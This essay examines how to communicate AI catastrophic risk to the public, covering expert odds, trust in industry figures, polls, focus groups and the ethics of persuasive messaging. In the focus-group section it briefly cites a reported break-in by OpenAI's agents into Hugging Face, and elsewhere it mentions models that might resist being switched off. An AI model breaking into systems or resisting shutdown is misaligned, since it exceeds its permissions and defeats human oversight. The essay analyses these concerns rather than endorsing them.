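Experts often attach a number to their warnings. Blaze Media's *AI’s PR is in the toilet*, an opinion column, lists Musk's "only a 20% chance of annihilation", Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Hinton's 10% to 20%. It argues that such statements add to public unease. That is plausible, but the column also attributes the unease to films, job losses and low-quality AI content, and gives no data to separate these causes.

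No published experiment seems to have tested how the public reacts to stated odds of an AI catastrophe. A 10% chance might make one person think of Russian roulette and reassure another that everything will probably be fine. Hearing that experts' estimates range from below 1% to 99%, as Field reports, could worry people, convince them that nobody knows anything, or let them adopt whichever figure suits them. An experiment could give one group a single estimate, another the full range, and a third the finding that half of the researchers in a large survey put the risk at 10% or more, then compare their answers with those of people who saw no figures.

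The public doesn't always accept what experts agree on. *Tech's own goal*, published in IPS Journal, reports that about 88% of scientists in one survey judged genetically modified food to be safe, but only 37% of Americans agreed in 2014 and 27% in 2020. It argues that people rely more on whether they trust the institutions involved than on the science, which most of them can't check.

The comparison with AI is loose. Those scientists were trying to reassure people, and alarming claims may spread more easily than reassuring ones. Many people may also never have heard that scientists agreed, so the figures may not show how they would respond to being told. Experts also agree less about AI. They broadly support research on catastrophic risks but disagree enormously about how likely those risks are, so a campaigner could honestly claim a consensus on supporting the research but not on the odds.

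### Warnings from people who build AI

People who work at AI companies know things that outsiders don't, but they may also have a commercial interest in what they say. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argues that calling AI immensely powerful, even dangerous, supports the idea that only a few companies can build it safely. This message impresses investors and frightens customers. People who leave AI companies also face suspicion. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he stressed that his warning was not a marketing ploy, but some commentators didn't believe him, according to Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*.

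How much a warning should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely the warning would be if the danger were real than if it weren't. Suppose a person gives a serious danger a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. They think there is a 50% chance that a chief executive would warn about it if it were real, and a 40% chance if it weren't, because warnings attract investors. After hearing the warning, they should multiply the odds by 50/40, which gives 1.25 to 9, or about 12%. Now suppose they start from the same 10% and see an employee resign in protest. If they think the chance of that resignation was 50% if the danger were real and only 5% if it weren't, the odds become 10 to 9, or about 53%.

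By this reasoning, resignations deserve more weight than speeches because the person gives something up. But a company with 3,000 employees will probably lose someone this way even if there is no danger. If each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning out of needless alarm, the chance that at least one does is 95% (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). So it matters how many people leave and what they knew. People who sincerely believe their warnings can also be wrong.

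The theory that warnings about AI are marketing does not easily explain why some in the industry want them to stop. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has called the backlash against AI "extremely hurtful" and blamed it on "doomers", as Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology* reported. AI companies need customers and communities willing to accept data centres, so frightening the public is a risky way to advertise. Still, a warning could help one company raise money while hurting the industry as a whole.

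The public seems able to believe a warning without trusting the person who gives it. In spring 2026, 1,087 Americans answered questions about AI aloud for Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026). One question quoted Elon Musk calling AI a "fundamental existential risk" and asked whether they trusted him to manage it. His warnings impressed many respondents, but a majority didn't trust him to manage the risk, and several pointed out unprompted that he was building what he warned about. Others thought his intelligence and record made him better suited than most. Americans have unusually strong feelings about Musk, so the answers may not apply to less famous insiders.

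Industry leaders who warn the public about AI don't appear to gain much trust by doing so. CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine people in the industry to act responsibly on AI. According to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*, 75% distrusted Amodei, who has warned about AI more than most. The share was about 70% for both Altman, who has also given warnings, and Huang, who objects to them. The pollsters didn't ask why, so some respondents may have been judging the companies, or people they had barely heard of.

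Focus groups suggest that hearing about an incident may persuade some people more than hearing warnings from famous people. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in which conservatives and liberals used dials to record their reactions as they listened to a script about AI risk. The July 2026 script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which left conservatives unconvinced. The August script replaced them with the story of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

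But the scripts also differed in other ways. The August version acknowledged that the subject sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. Any of these changes could have helped, and focus groups are too small to show how common a reaction is. An experiment could attribute the same warning at random to a chief executive, a professor or an employee who had resigned, and describe the break-in to a fourth group. It could then ask everyone how likely they think a catastrophe is and whether they suspect a sales pitch.

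### Which danger to put first

Campaigners who agree that AI could cause extinction disagree about whether to say so first.

Trippenbach and colleagues would begin with harms people already recognise, such as lost jobs and chatbots that damage children's relationships or mental health. They cite internet searches for "AI suicide", which rose sharply in August 2025 after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time, after staying near zero through earlier warnings about extinction. They hope that separate worries about AI will combine into one lasting cause, as worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy combined into "the environment". A law prompted by a child's death might require safety tests before release and independent audits, and regulators could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks.

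The main uncertainty in this strategy is whether that would happen. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could stall at age limits for chatbots. Voters who joined because they were worried about jobs might be satisfied with money for retraining. Testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm also doesn't show whether a model will resist being switched off, so the later regulator would need new tests and probably new political support.

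The case for putting extinction first is that some measures, such as a ban on superintelligence, make little sense as a response to deepfakes or unemployment. The Existential Risk Observatory thinks most people are still unlikely to support rules aimed specifically at extinction while so few think of the risk unprompted. It also reports that people who are aware of the risk often support strong measures, such as a government-mandated pause. That doesn't show that awareness creates support, because people who already distrust AI may pay more attention to warnings about extinction. Many people who weren't aware of the risk also supported strong measures.

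Engagious recommends that a message begin with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, move on to the break-in at Hugging Face, then to catastrophe, and end with specific rules. This order is meant to win people's trust with familiar problems before asking them to consider an unfamiliar one. The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi give some support to combining present harms with catastrophe, since reading about extinction didn't make people dismiss present harms. But Engagious didn't compare its order with any other, so the summer's tests can't show that it works best.

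The dispute may hardly matter for some policies. Participants in Engagious' first round supported six measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The measures in its recommended message include government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch". A campaigner who wants only these measures may not need to convince anyone that humanity could die out. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation", so the policy a campaign proposes could affect support as much as the danger it warns about.

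### Choosing a message for its effect

An effective message can still mislead. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that stories like Adam Raine's exploit the availability heuristic, which leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be. They still recommend using vivid stories of present harms, "regardless of how common they may be". A critic could object that this takes advantage of a known error in judgment instead of correcting it. The objection is stronger if the campaigner is really worried about extinction and doesn't tell the audience.

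A reasonable defence of this strategy is that every campaign has to choose what to mention, and choosing a true story people care about isn't lying. Preventing the deaths is a good reason to regulate chatbots even if superintelligence never arrives. Trippenbach and colleagues also published their reasoning, so the strategy isn't secret.

Campaigners who lead with extinction can also mislead people. They might quote only the most frightening expert, or cite the Harvard audience's 70% without mentioning that it assumed companies would be unimpeded and came from people who had chosen to attend. If an audience already overestimates the risk, a talk that raises its estimates makes them less accurate.

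A campaign that misleads people can also backfire. IPS Journal notes that many people who doubt vaccines believe companies put profits first and hide side effects. A public that already suspects that AI warnings are advertisements might be just as unforgiving of a campaign that hid its purpose or inflated its numbers.

Campaigners could test what people know as well as what they feel, by asking factual questions before and after participants see a message. For a message about chatbots and suicide, participants could estimate how often such deaths occur. For one about extinction, they could estimate what share of AI researchers put the risk above 10%. If support for regulation grows while the answers become less accurate, the message has persuaded people by misinforming them.
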